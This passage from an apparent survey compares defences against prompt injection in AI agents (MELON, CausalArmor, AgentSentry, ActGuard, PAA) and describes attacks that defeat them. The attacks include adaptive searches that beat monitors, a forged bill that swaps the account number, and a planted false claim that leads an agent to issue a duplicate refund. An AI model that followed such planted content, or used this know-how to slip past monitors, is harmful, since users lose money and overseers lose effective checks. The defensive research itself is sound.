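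Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which has 60 harmless tasks and 560 attack cases. AgentDyn's tasks are longer and include legitimate instructions from third parties, which a defence must not remove. With GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they report attack success as low as that of the best defences they compared, and task completion close to the level without attacks. The comparison did not include MELON, CausalArmor or AgentSentry. ActGuard's overhead varies with the task, since an unexpected tool requires extra scoring by an 8-billion-parameter model and suspicious passages require a call to the verifier.

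*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also treats tools and arguments separately, but without replaying the agent. The system turns the record of a run into a graph that links each tool name and each argument to the earlier text it depended on, then applies security rules to the graph. They report that 3% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded and that the system lowered task completion by about one percentage point.

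### The same methods under one test

The published results come from different models and attacks, so they can't show which method is best. Zhang and colleagues ran several defences on the same tasks. The ranges cover their three models.

| Defence | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks with a wrong intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26–39% | 40–58% | 0% |
| DeBERTa text detector | 10–18% | 18–30% | 61–65% |
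| MELON | 1–2% | 28–41% | 14–24% |
| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 48–56% | 45–66% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 72–82% | 2–5% |

MELON and CausalArmor performed worse in this comparison than in their developers' own tests. MELON's false-alarm rate with GPT-4o was 23.71%, compared with the 9.28% that Zhu and colleagues measured. The developers of a competing method ran the comparison, and differences in setup may explain part of the gap. The methods also intervene differently, since MELON stops the agent while CausalArmor cleans a passage and lets the agent continue. CausalArmor's agents still completed 68% to 71% of harmless tasks.

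CausalArmor may intervene so often partly because of its formula for influence. When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the request is why the agent sends money, but only the bill contains the account number. Without the bill, a model has almost no chance of producing the right number, so the bill can have more influence than the request even when there is no attack.

### Attackers who know about the check

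All of these methods have a model read the attacker's text, so that text can affect the check itself. MELON depends on this, because its masked agent exposes a planted instruction by following it. CausalArmor and ActGuard also depend on models that clean or judge suspicious text. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows which smaller model estimates influence could tune an attack against it, and recommend keeping the model's identity secret or changing the model regularly.

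*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which Fomin cites, reports that an automated search for attacks reached a 76% success rate against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B. MELON's own tests, which used fixed attack templates, had found an average of 1.3% on that model. Borji's feature-distance detector similarly did worse once the attack allowed for it, although the search against MELON needed no explicit knowledge of the defence.

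A defence can also keep attack success low by doing nothing. *MINE* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested MELON on questions about documents, using an attack designed to get past MINE's own filter. Attack success stayed low, but accuracy fell to 9.8% on one dataset and 0.9% on a version with longer documents, because the system discarded the documents it needed to answer. MELON wasn't built for answering questions, but the result shows why attack success should be reported alongside task completion.

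Zhang and colleagues tried to defeat AgentSentry with 36 attack variants, 19 of which worked on an undefended agent. AgentSentry stopped 17 of those 19. It did less well when planted content had to persist over many steps. In that test, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless tasks. Half of the 96 attacks kept the authorised tool and recipient but were designed to make the agent collect more information than the user wanted. Seven of these 48 attacks succeeded, compared with 43 when the rule that checks for growing influence was removed.

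### When the document supplies a false fact

System-call monitors failed when an attacker kept a normal call and changed its arguments. The newer methods all take arguments into account, but in different ways.

| Method | Treatment of arguments |
|---|---|
| MELON | Compares most arguments by similarity, but only the recipients for emails |
| CausalArmor | Includes them in the probability of the whole call |
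| AgentSentry | Requires every argument to match after standardising the format |
| ActGuard | Searches for their source and has a model judge it |

MELON ignores the text of an email, which helps it match two versions of the same malicious message but prevents it from distinguishing a harmful message from a harmless one to the same person. AgentSentry avoids this problem by using exact matching, but even a complete record of a tool call's arguments doesn't show whether they are correct.

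The honest December bill and a forged copy that differs only in the account number form a small distribution-matched test. In both cases, the user asks the agent to pay the bill. MELON should stop both payments, because the masked agent would pay whichever account the bill names. CausalArmor should attribute nearly the same influence to both bills. AgentSentry's cleaning is meant to keep facts such as account numbers, so both payments should still go through. ActGuard would find the line containing the number, but its verifier would treat the number as an ordinary payment detail in both cases.

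Changing the number is a label-changing edit because the user authorised a payment to the company, not to a thief. The planted goal is so close to the user's that the agent acts for the same reasons in both cases. Both attacks that got past AgentSentry in the test of 19 similarly used a plausible false value instead of an instruction. Zhang and colleagues state that replay doesn't determine whether such a value is true.

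A more reliable check would compare the number with a record the attacker can't edit, such as the account the user paid last month. AgentSentry checks sensitive arguments before it allows a revised action, but it accepts the cleaned document as support for them.

### Attacked runs matched with harmless ones

In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger test of this kind. They first recorded the coding agents Claude Code and Codex completing tasks without an attack. They then ran the agent again from the same starting state, with planted content designed for each task. They kept attacks that achieved their goal in at least two connected steps while the agent continued its main task. This produced 479 pairs of runs, with the planted content as the only deliberate difference within each pair.

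In one harmless run, the agent issued two refunds and noted that a third order had already been refunded. In the attacked run, a tool result contained a false claim that the earlier refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, then refunded the third order again, for $3,612.59. The user's request to handle refunds still helps explain this action, so a check that tests only whether the request influenced the action would probably not flag it.

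The pairs contain 3,112 pending actions that could have a lasting or outside effect. An action counts as harmful if the planted content caused it and it advances the attacker's goal. Human reviewers decided which attacks to keep, and the researchers fixed the labels before testing any defence. An attacked run also contains harmless actions, so a defence can't score well just by recognising that the run was attacked.

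The researchers' own method, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), uses a model to trace where each part of an action came from and what led the agent to choose it. Legitimate actions often depend on outside data, so PAA doesn't block an action for that alone. The source must also have an unjustified effect on the action, and must either push the agent towards it without qualification or conflict with other evidence. Ordinary code checks that the passages the model cites exist.

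| Defence, using Claude Sonnet 5 | Agent | Harmful actions blocked | Other actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | Claude Code | 86.1% | 6.0% |
| PAA | Codex | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| ARGUS | Claude Code | 44.1% | 32.5% |
| ARGUS | Codex | 47.3% | 15.8% |

ARGUS, an earlier method that looks for trusted support for each action, was the strongest of the existing defences in this comparison. The comparison did not include MELON, CausalArmor, AgentSentry or ActGuard, so their scores on these pairs are unknown. PAA's advantage was less consistent when GPT-5.5 did the judging. Because the researchers kept only successful attacks, the results don't show how often such attacks work.

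In 87.5% of attacked Claude Code runs and 88.7% of attacked Codex runs, the first action that PAA blocked was harmful. This suggests that PAA usually didn't stop runs before the harmful action. But the researchers calculated these figures from recorded runs, so the agents could not respond to a block. They also excluded attacks aimed at the auditing model, which reads the same planted content as the agent.

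Even PAA's low false-block rate could be a burden in everyday use, because the runs average about three checked actions each. If errors on different actions were independent, 17% to 21% of harmless runs with three checked actions would have at least one action blocked by mistake.
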